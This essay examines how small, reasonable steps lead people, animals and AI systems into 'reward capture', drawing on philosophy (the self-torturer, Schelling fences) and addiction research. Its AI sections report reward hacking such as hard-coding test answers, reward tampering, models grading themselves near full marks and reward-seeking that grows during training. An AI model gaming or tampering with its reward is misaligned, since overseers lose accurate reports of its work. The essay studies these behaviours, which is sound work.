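# How small, reasonable steps lead to reward capture in people and AI systems

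## What is reward capture, and how can it happen without a decision?

Reward capture occurs when a person, an AI system or an organisation makes choices that serve a signal of how well they are doing, at the expense of the goal behind that signal. People can reach this state through a series of ordinary choices. Suppose a woman buys a wristband that counts her steps, to help her get healthier. In the first month she takes the stairs. In the second she replaces her Saturday swim with a long walk, since the wristband does not count swimming and a walk is exercise too. By winter she is pacing the kitchen at eleven at night, because she is only 900 steps short of 10,000 and it takes ten minutes. After a year she has stopped swimming, sleeps less and has a sore hip, but her step count is higher than ever. She would not have agreed to this outcome when she bought the wristband.

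In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives step counts as one example of what he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and the simple versions come to dominate the person's practical reasoning. Nguyen grants that a score is attractive because it gives clear feedback and a well-defined scale to compete on, but the wearer of a step counter hands over the work of deciding what matters. Value capture is the nearest established term to "reward capture", a working label that is somewhat wider because it also covers laboratory animals and AI models that may have no rich values to simplify. "Comfort choice", also a working label, means a choice that makes the chooser's own situation easier or more pleasant and has a sensible reason of its own. An example is working from home on a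 day of heavy rain.

### Reward signals and what can go wrong with them

A reward signal is a score, feeling or other measure of how well a learner is doing, such as a student's exam grade. Most reward signals are proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure directly. The exam grade, for example, stands in for knowledge of the subject. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, and developers train language models in the same way, using scores from an automated grader as the reward.

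Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a coding model asked to write a function that passes ten tests might just write in the ten expected answers. Reward tampering goes further and changes the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of pursuing the goal it stands for. A student would be wireheading if she could switch on the feeling of having understood a proof, and did that instead of reading proofs.

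Writers use these terms inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function that stays intact, and they note that other writers use "wireheading" for much the same problems. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. In their training runs, models rewarded according to their own grades gave themselves nearly full marks on a summarising task, while their accuracy stayed low.

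### The rats and the lever

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment with a misplaced electrode. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University in Montreal, studying whether rats found mild electrical stimulation of the brain pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Thompson (1999) quotes Olds's account in the biographical memoir *James Olds*. One electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds stimulated that rat whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept returning there. On the second day, the experimenters tried to draw it to corner B by giving it a small shock for each step in that direction. It reached corner B within five minutes. After that, they could lead the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a shock for each step toward that spot.

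Olds and Milner published the discovery that electrical brain stimulation can act as a reward in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). The first animal they tested with a lever that delivered the current stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. They also withheld food from a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms and brain stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there, without reaching the food.

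How completely self-stimulation took over a rat's behavior depended on where the electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, kept pressing a lever to stimulate themselves until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with its electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the lever for one hour or 24, which Olds interpreted as genuine satiation. These results are more mixed than the popular version, repeated by Everitt and colleagues, in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

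In the 1958 apparatus, the pedal sat beneath the only opening in the box, so a rat that looked out would step on it by accident. After the first shock, the rat searched the box until it stepped on the pedal again, and after the second or third it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. It never had to compare a life at the pedal with some other life. The rat's case only partly matches the woman's, however, because we can't know what the rat would have refused beforehand.

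### The single decision

In the standard AI version of reward capture, an agent sees that it can control its own reward, works out that this yields more reward than doing the task, and takes control. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) illustrates this with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that can rewrite whatever the agent observes, including its reward. The paper's idealised agent is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical design that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected return.

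The argument takes a few lines. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is then worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if worlds without a box pay full reward. The first figure overtakes the second when

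P > 1/(2 − r),

so the agent switches by then at the latest. If honest work pays 0.5 on average, that is a confidence of two-thirds; if it pays 0.9, about 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau also considered agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their inputs, and concluded that these would use the box as well. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has reason to leave it alone, because the box hides the part of the world that it has still to learn about.

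Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive more generally. An agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering is a means to reward, if it can tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. This explains when an agent has an incentive to tamper, but not how a learner that currently does its job would start tampering. The usual assumption is that the learner calculates that tampering would bring more reward, and then tampers.

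### What makes a slide

A slide works differently. It is a series of steps that meets three conditions:

- Each step is small.
- Each step passes the standard in force when the chooser takes it.
- The chooser would have refused the end if someone had offered it at the start.

The woman with the wristband meets all of these conditions. The agent with the delusion box fails the one on size, because a single step takes it from working for its reward in the world to not needing the world for reward at all. The argument has no stage at which it uses the box a little. Size matters because the chooser or an overseer can notice a large step and stop it. The agent also would not have refused the end. If someone had proved to it on the first day that the box was real, it would have used the box that day, though its designers would have refused.

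It may be hard to tell what a trained AI model would have refused, because its preferences form during the same training that changes them. A workable test would be to describe the end state to an early version of the model and see whether it refuses.

One mechanism that can drive a slide is accumulation, in which small losses add up while the person's standard stays the same. Losing ten minutes of sleep to finish a step count is reasonable on any given night, but the woman never asks herself whether it is worth doing for three hundred nights. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that choices spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, can be consistently worse than necessary by the person's own preferences. Someone in this position will usually object when she sees the total.

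She may not object if her standard has shifted along with her behavior. Pacing at eleven at night seems normal to someone who was pacing at half past ten last month. She is using a rolling baseline, which compares the present with the recent past. A fixed baseline would compare it with the week she bought the wristband.

Reinforcement works without any comparison. The wristband buzzes at 10,000 steps, the buzz is pleasant, and she becomes a little more likely to pace the next evening. This change meets her current standard only in the weak sense that she never applied one, and she may have come up with any reason she gives for it afterwards. Real cases often mix these mechanisms. For example, the buzz starts a habit, the habit changes her idea of a normal evening, and the lost sleep adds up.

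### Does the learner have to want reward?

The main objection to the wireheading story comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led them there, such as that it will be fun to see friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the reward doesn't strengthen a wish for reward. Similarly, an AI that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin should come to care about rubbish and bins. If it later learns of a button that delivers reward directly, it has no particular motive to press it, and it has a reason not to, because pressing it would turn the AI into something that no longer puts rubbish away. Turner accepts that AIXI would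 wirehead, but AIXI is built to maximise reward, and he sees no evidence that real training tends towards anything like it.

This is a strong reply to the worry about a single decision, but it is weaker against a gradual slide, because the agent's refusal depends on seeing where the button leads. Turner does not dispute that an AI that hits the button by chance early in training would be more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away until the AI can model the effects of pressing it, much as one keeps cocaine out of a crib. That works for things that are recognisable as buttons, but a small change like swapping a swim for a walk is not recognisable as one.

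Reinforcement can also carry a learner towards reward capture when the learner has no wish for reward whatever. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for how a trait of a model's outputs changes with one training update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of it a given output shows, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs that show more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of each other answer by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, and flattery rises from 50 to 55 per cent. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure flattery, as long as flattering answers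 happen to score well. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues found that an unrewarded trait rose when it was positively correlated with answer quality and fell when it was negatively correlated, even though the reward function stayed the same.

Training reinforces a cheat more directly when the cheat itself earns reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in a common RL method for language models, the weight a behaviour gains from each batch of training is proportional to the share of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) that show it, multiplied by how far those rollouts beat the average reward. What the model wants is not part of the calculation. If two cheats beat the average by the same amount, one that appears in 1% of rollouts gains a tenth as much weight as one that appears in 10%. Each gain makes the cheat more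 common, which makes the next gain larger. Growth is therefore slow at first and then fast, until the cheat is so common that the average reward approaches its own.

A wish for reward can still develop during training. In Turner's example, if the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought along with others. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he stands by his main claim but thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before RL begins. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive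 Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of it, and reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that act on beliefs about what their grader rewards. Using this stricter definition, they found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training sided with the grader more often as RL went on.

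## How can every step be reasonable and the result be bad?

A person can slide into reward capture without wanting reward for its own sake. She can also do so without making any choice that looks like a mistake, and philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about how to explain this.

### The self-torturer

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one notch and the next. Each week he may try all the settings and compare them. The dial then returns to where it was, and he can either stay there or move up one notch and receive $10,000. He can never move down. If he moves up every week, he will have $10 million after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, but he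 will be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

Write A < B to mean that he prefers stopping at B to stopping at A. He likes money and can't feel a single notch, so 0 < 1, 1 < 2 and so on up the dial. But he would rather be poor and comfortable than rich and in agony, so 1,000 < 0. His preferences form a loop:

0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0.

This violates transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. Standard rational choice theory requires transitivity, partly because people whose preferences violate it are easy to exploit. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay a dollar each time to swap his computer for one he prefers. After three trades, he has the computer he started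 with and three dollars less.

Calling the self-torturer irrational doesn't help much, because it is hard to say which preference he should give up. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), compare him with an amnesiac who gets the same offers. The amnesiac forgets each offer, thinks an old injury causes his pain and expects no further offers. He also ends up in agony, but he seems to have chosen sensibly given what he knew. The self-torturer knows about the whole series, so people expect more of him. The woman with the wristband falls between the two men, because she could look back over the whole year but uses a rolling baseline.

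Quinn thought that most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. One more bite of food is pleasant and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but a great many bites do. Groups can be in the same position, even when their members agree about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises Andreou's example of a community that values both its health and luxuries whose production causes pollution. Another month of luxuries makes no significant difference to anyone's health, so the community can keep choosing one more month until people are ill.

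### Is each notch harmless?

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), deny that it is. In their version, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the man first tries the settings in different orders during a trial period. He describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and at the end he gets a tally of how often he gave each description to each setting. His descriptions of 0 and 1,000 will differ, so the tally must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. He can't feel that difference on any given day, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and he should take it into account.

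There is also a logical reason why he must be able to detect a difference between some neighbouring settings. Suppose he could never tell two neighbours apart, even by comparing each of them with a third setting. Then he couldn't tell 0 from 1, and he couldn't tell 0 from 2 either, because 2 would compare with 0 exactly as its neighbour 1 does. By the same reasoning, he couldn't tell 0 from 3, from 4 or eventually from 1,000, but he can easily tell 0 from 1,000.

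If the notches have a cost, there should be a best place to stop. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this to the textbook economics of pollution, in which a society should allow pollution up to the point where one more unit does more harm than good. To see how this works with made-up numbers, suppose that each payment is worth 4 units of well-being to the man, and that moving up to notch n costs him n/100 units. His total at notch n is then

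W(n) = 4n − n(n + 1)/200.

He gains from every move up to notch 399, breaks even on notch 400 and loses 0.01 units on notch 401. At 400 he is 798 units better off than he was at the start. At 799 he is back to zero, and at 1,000 he is 1,005 units worse off. Every move after 400 is a mistake, but the first ones are too small for him to notice. On this view he should stop at notch 400, or wherever he is if he has already passed it.

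Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the advice goes wrong when there is only one offer. They imagine Barry, whose back hurts about as much as a setting partway up the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. It seems obvious that he may accept. But standard theory doesn't let the value of one more notch depend on whether more offers will follow, so anyone who should stop at 400 in the series should also turn down a one-off move from 400 to 401. This objection is weaker than it looks. If the money is worth 4 units to Barry and the extra pain is 4.01 units bad for him, he should turn down the one-off offer too, though accepting would leave him only 0.01 units worse off. The advice sounds absurd mainly because nobody can measure their own pain that finely.

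Their example of smoking is harder to answer. Suppose smoke does no cumulative damage and each cigarette carries the same chance of starting a cancer, say 1 in 200,000 (an invented figure). Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 77 per cent chance of cancer. Yet every cigarette offered the same pleasure for the same tiny risk, so there is no equivalent of notch 400. For a person with stable preferences, standard theory then recommends either always smoking or never smoking. It doesn't allow for wanting to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, which seems perfectly sensible.

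### Stopping without a best place to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from projects that have no exact finishing line, such as writing a book. A book takes thousands of small acts of writing, none of them essential. The writer can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she does this every time, she won't finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational. The project requires her to write enough over the whole period, and it permits her to write at a given moment even if reading the newspaper would be better for that moment considered alone.

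The self-torturer has two such projects, a life fairly free of pain and a decent amount of money. At notch 400 he may stop, even though he would prefer 401, or he may go on. He only has to stop somewhere acceptable. Barry should take his $100,000, because a single injection doesn't threaten his comfort the way a long series would.

This fits much of ordinary life. People who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually stop in time to finish it, without setting a rule. But under this account the self-torturer gets no warning. At notches 400, 450 and 500 he can tell himself that he is free to stop later, and he may be right each time. *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (Elson, 2016) also argues that the case doesn't justify revising the theory of choice, because Tenenbaum and Raffman haven't shown that it is more than a version of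 the paradox of the heap. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing all of them does. Tenenbaum and Raffman had replied in advance that the self-torturer has an extra problem, because at each notch he must also decide whether the money makes up for the pain.

Another group of philosophers would have the man choose a stopping point before he starts. In Michael Bratman's version, as Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, a man who planned to stop at notch 400 should ask himself at that notch whether he would regret going on. Bratman thinks he would, because if he drops this plan, he has little reason to expect that he will keep any other plan to stop before the top. He must therefore stop at 400. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he could stop at 401, with more money and no pain that he can notice. They disagree partly about how likely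 a man who passes his planned stop is to keep going, which is a question of fact, and the answer surely varies from one man to another.

Andreou gives plans a smaller role. In her book *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson summarises, she points out that the man can sort the settings into categories, such as fantastic and terrible, even though his preferences among individual settings form a loop. It is irrational for him to end up in a worse category when a better one is available. If notch 400 is in the best category, he may stop there or go on as long as he stays in that category. According to her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he has to favour an earlier intention only where he would otherwise defeat his own ends. So he must keep a plan to stop at 400 if dropping it would take him to the top, but not if he would stop safely at 410.

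Budolfson doubts that anyone at notch 0 could make a good plan. The man has never lived with years of constant pain or with $4 million, so he can't know whether the best range is around notch 15 or notch 400. Budolfson's advice is to go up one notch at a time until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. At notch 400 this means going on, because he can't yet tell. How well the advice works depends on how soon he notices. With the made-up numbers above, he loses only 13 of his 798 units if he stops at 450, but 201 if he doesn't notice until 600.

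### Taking whatever pays more now

Sometimes the tempting option looks better at every moment, even after it has done a lot of damage. Herrnstein and Prelec studied the habit that leads people to keep choosing it, which they called melioration. People shift towards whichever option is more rewarding now and ignore how their choice will affect later rewards.

Suppose an employee repeatedly chooses between demanding work and a comfort choice, such as sorting her inbox. Let x be the share of comfort choices among her last 20 choices. A comfort choice gives her 10 − 8x points of satisfaction, and work gives her 6 − 8x. Both fall as x rises because unfinished work piles up and makes everything at the office less pleasant.

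Comfort always pays 4 points more than work. But a comfort choice stays in the count for the next 20 choices, and takes 8/20 = 0.4 points off each of them, or 8 points in all. She gains 4 and loses 8. If she always works, she averages 6 points a choice, and if she always chooses comfort, she averages 2. For a steady mixture, her average is

x(10 − 8x) + (1 − x)(6 − 8x) = 6 − 4x,

so more comfort always means a lower average.

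She would take a while to find this out. The table shows what happens if she has always worked and then switches entirely to comfort.

| Comfort choices so far | Points from the latest one | Total gain or loss compared with working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +4 |
| 6 | 8 | +18 |
| 11 | 6 | +22 |
| 16 | 4 | +16 |
| 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 31 | 2 | −40 |

If she reviewed the change after 16 choices, she would find she was still ahead. By the time she is losing overall, going back to work has become unpleasant. Her first piece of work after a long run of comfort gives her 6 − 8 = −2 points, while another comfort choice would give her 2. If she keeps choosing work, she will be up to 22 points worse off than if she had stayed with comfort, and she won't catch up until the 21st choice. She is unlikely to persist unless she knows the rewards will recover.

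Choosing comfort isn't always a mistake in this example. If fewer than ten choices remain after this one, as on her last afternoon in the job, comfort gains her 4 points now and loses her fewer than 4 later. She might also choose it knowingly if she cares much less about the future than about the present. If each successive choice matters to her about 7 per cent less than the one before, the later losses roughly equal the 4 points she gains today, and with any steeper discount she will prefer comfort. The economic theory of rational addiction explains heavy drug use by a trade-off of this kind. In melioration, by contrast, she never compares today's gain with the later losses. She correctly sees that comfort gives her more points than work today, but she doesn't ask why both give her fewer than they did a month ago.

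William Vaughan tested this on pigeons in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization* (1981). The birds pecked at two keys for food, and how often each key delivered it depended on how a bird had recently divided its time between them. Vaughan set the rates so that one key delivered food more often at the time, but a bird that spent more time on it would get less food overall. The pigeons shifted towards that key, and their food intake fell. They could learn how the rates worked only by pecking, so the result doesn't show whether a person who knew the rule would make the same mistake.

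### When the steps change the chooser

The self-torturer and the employee want the same things throughout, but in other slides the steps change what the chooser wants. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives an example. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that will make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives.

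Suppose Gandhi decides that he can safely take five of these pills and no more. By the time he considers a sixth, he has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but 90 per cent seems fine to him. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 points less pacifist, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets.

Some of the advice for the self-torturer fails for Gandhi because each pill changes his values. Bratman's advice is to ask whether he will regret going on, but Gandhi the murderer has no regrets. Budolfson's is to go on until he can tell that he has gone too far, but Gandhi's idea of "too far" changes with each pill. The slide depends on his measuring each loss of pacifism from his current level. If he always measured from his original level and allowed himself to lose 5 points in total, he would stop at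 95 per cent with $5 million. But he would have to keep deferring to his original self after losing some of his pacifism, and nothing in the pill gives him a reason to.

### Why a fence can hold

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit before the pills change him. He could swear to take only five. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by picking an option that stands out. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a time will probably both choose noon. A Schelling fence coordinates a person with their later selves, so it helps if the limit is a number or rule that stands out.

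Alexander also gives an example without pills, in which he is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they will again. But if he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, playing for ten more minutes means giving up the only limit he was likely to respect, and probably playing for half the night.

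This is why a fence can hold when case-by-case judgment fails. It makes a person judge a small step together with the steps that would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick to the self-torturer, who will find it easier to refuse one more notch if he comes to see it as standing for every later notch. A fence also replaces a hard judgment with an easy one. Gandhi may not be able to judge whether 94 per cent is safe, but he can tell when he has taken five steps. Williamson (2024) explains in *Managing Temptation* that Andreou has argued that some failures of self-control are a kind of micromanagement of oneself, and a person with a fence has fewer decisions to supervise.

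The exact position of a fence is often arbitrary. Gandhi has no good reason to stop at five pills rather than six. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) says that there may be good reasons for choosing roughly a certain number, but that they are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. This makes any fence hard to defend, since one more step past it would always be harmless. A person can accept this and still keep the limit if she thinks she would probably go much further without it. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, Duncan MacIntosh even suggests that the self-torturer should pick his stopping notch at random from a safe range.

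A badly placed fence can cost more than it saves. In the made-up example, the self-torturer does best at notch 400. Suppose that without a fence he would slide all the way to 1,000 with probability q and otherwise stop at 400. His expected well-being is then

798(1 − q) − 1,005q = 798 − 1,803q.

A fence at notch 100 that is certain to hold gives him 349.5 and is worth having only if q is above about 25 per cent. A fence at 300 gives him 748.5 and is worth having if q is above about 3 per cent. A fence at 900 would stop him only after he was already worse off than if he had never put on the device. So he should want a strict fence only if he is bad at stopping, and in that case he should want one even if he has to set it too low.

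The calculation assumes that he knows roughly where the best point is. If, as Budolfson thinks, he has to learn this as he goes, an early fence may keep him from finding out. He could instead set a limit that he can change only after a month's delay and with the agreement of someone who isn't wearing a device. Fences are most useful where the harm is large and irreversible and the chooser's judgment may shift along the way, which is one argument for the few firm rules in AI companies' guidelines for their models. Where people can easily undo a step and will still recognise a bad result, they can usually do better by deciding each case on its merits.

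### Is this a slippery-slope fallacy?

Arguing against a harmless step only because a harmful one could follow is the slippery-slope fallacy. Alexander opens his essay with an alien who raises this objection. When people tell the alien that they won't ban Holocaust denial because that would be a step towards banning unpopular political views, it replies that they could ban Holocaust denial and nothing else. The self-torturer could likewise stop at notch 1 with $10,000 and no pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the same point against Bratman. They argue that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before reaching the top of the dial, because the top is plainly unacceptable.

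The objection is fair, and a story in which someone happens to take every step doesn't answer it. To show that a slope is real, one has to show that the end is bad by the chooser's original standards. Otherwise she may have changed her mind for good reasons, like someone who tries one vegetarian meal a week and five years later eats no meat. One also has to show that taking a step makes the next one more likely. In Gandhi's case, the pill weakens the value that would have made him refuse. In the employee's case, this effect is weaker, because comfort's advantage stays at 4 points however often she chooses it. That advantage explains why she keeps choosing comfort, but not why she would have been safe if she had never started.

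The push also has to be strong enough to outlast every chance to stop. If the self-torturer has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping for good at each notch, he has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching notch 1,000. If the chance of stopping is 1 in 1,000, he gets there 37 per cent of the time. A slope with hundreds of steps therefore needs a very steady push, and showing that each step is "likely" to lead to the next is far from enough. A short slope needs a less steady one. With ten steps and a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each, about 35 per cent of people reach the bottom.

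Looking only at people who ended up with a bad result can lead us to overestimate how much each step pushes people toward the next. Nearly every heavy drinker started with an occasional drink, but so did nearly everyone who still drinks occasionally. Even if people who take an early step are more likely than others to take later ones, they might have taken the later ones anyway. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who takes the first step and then give everyone the same opportunity to take the second.

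## What does addiction research show about escalation?

Researchers can test what leads to escalation in rats because they can choose which animals get early exposure to cocaine or alcohol. They can't assign people to years of using either drug to see who escalates.

### One hour or six

In 1998, Serge Ahmed and George Koob published what became the standard experiment on escalation. Rats pressed a lever to inject cocaine into a vein. Over 22 sessions, twelve rats had the lever for one hour a day and another twelve for six hours. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) reports that the one-hour rats took a low, steady amount throughout. By the fifth session, the six-hour rats were taking significantly more than on their first day, and their intake kept rising.

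The rats with six-hour sessions took more cocaine in total because they had more time, but that doesn't explain why their intake rose over time. They also came to take more than the other rats in the first hour of a session, when both groups had the same access to the drug.

Ahmed and Koob then offered both groups the same range of doses, from about 0.03 to 0.25 milligrams per injection. All the rats took more injections when the doses were weaker, as if to keep their cocaine at a particular level. That level was almost twice as high for the six-hour rats at every dose. Ahmed and Koob inferred that these rats' "hedonic set point" had risen, meaning roughly that they needed more of the drug to feel all right. In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, Ahmed and Koob (1999) cut the six-hour rats back to one hour a day. The rats' intake fell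 very slowly and was still raised after two months.

Other laboratories have seen the same rise, though not in every rat. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* (2020) reports that intake rose with long access and stayed stable with short access. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, de Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024) gave 567 genetically diverse rats six-hour access to cocaine. About 80 per cent escalated, while the rest never took much more per hour than they had in shorter sessions. The rats that escalated most also tended to work hardest for an injection and to keep pressing the lever when some injections came with a foot shock.

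The contrast between short and long access is less clear in a newer experiment. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, found that 37 rats from the same diverse stock also increased their intake during two-hour sessions, starting with the second one. Short sessions therefore don't guarantee steady use, though some of that early rise may just be rats learning what the lever does.

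### A reference point that moves

The six-hour rats could also have doubled their intake at every dose because cocaine had become half as effective for them. To find out whether the rats' starting point had changed, Ahmed, Koob and two colleagues put electrodes in the hypothalamus, where Olds had put some of his, and measured the weakest current a rat would work for. The higher this threshold, the less the brain's reward system responds.

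In rats with six-hour access, the reward threshold rose from session to session because it hadn't come back down before the next one began. It stayed level in rats with one-hour access and in rats that got no cocaine. The threshold rose before cocaine use did, and the rats whose thresholds rose fastest also escalated most (a correlation of 0.78). Over 12 days, rats with six-hour access went from about 76 injections a day to 125. A test dose of cocaine still improved the reward system's response as much as before, which is evidence against the idea that the drug had simply become weaker.

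The amount taken in one session also mattered. Koob and colleagues describe an experiment in which 10 or 20 injections lowered the threshold 15 minutes later and had no effect after two hours. After 40, the threshold was lower at first but higher than normal two and 24 hours later. After 80, it was still above normal two days later.

Koob and Michel Le Moal explain such results by allostasis, in which the body keeps itself working by changing the level it maintains, rather than returning to a fixed level as it does with temperature (homeostasis). When a drug makes an animal feel good, the brain responds by damping its reward circuits and activating its stress circuits. This counter-reaction outlasts the drug. If the animal takes the next dose before the counter-reaction has faded, it starts from a lower point, takes more to compensate, and sets off a larger counter-reaction.

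A toy model with made-up numbers shows how this leads to escalation. Suppose a rat takes 10 units of cocaine on a normal day, plus one unit for every point by which its mood starts below normal. Each unit later costs it half a point of mood, and half of any deficit is still there the next morning. If this morning's deficit is D, tomorrow's will be

½[D + ½(10 + D)] = ¾D + 2.5.

The rat takes 10 units on the first day, 12.5 on the second and 14.4 on the third, and its intake eventually levels off at 20. If only a quarter of the deficit remained each morning, its intake would level off at 12. If the rat recovered completely overnight, its intake would stay at 10.

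On this account, the earliest sign of trouble is a change in how the animal feels between doses, before its intake clearly changes. A person might find ordinary mornings and pleasures a bit flat. To notice, she would need to compare how she feels with a fixed baseline rather than with the day before. At its tenth session, the rat in the toy model starts the day more than 9 points below normal, but only a quarter of a point below the day before.

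The threshold experiment doesn't prove that low mood causes the escalation. The experimenters controlled how long each rat had the lever, and longer access could have raised both the thresholds and the cocaine use. *The dark side of emotion*, a review from the same line of research, reports that extended access to methamphetamine, heroin or nicotine similarly raises thresholds.

### Wanting more without liking it more

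In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) think that escaping bad feelings is not the main reason people with addictions take drugs. If it were, the addiction should end when the bad feelings do, but people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, when they are not in distress. Some drugs that cause only mild withdrawal are also very addictive.

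Robinson and Berridge's own theory separates liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

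The theory then takes three steps:

1. In vulnerable individuals, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly. This change, called sensitisation, can last for years.
2. Dopamine produces "wanting" and not pleasure, so the pull of the drug grows while the pleasure stays the same or declines.
3. The brain ties the stronger pull to whatever accompanied the drug, such as a street corner or a lighter, so these cues can set off an urge long after the person has quit.

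Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed heavy drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. People can also want a drug without knowing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were placebos and that they were trying each equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

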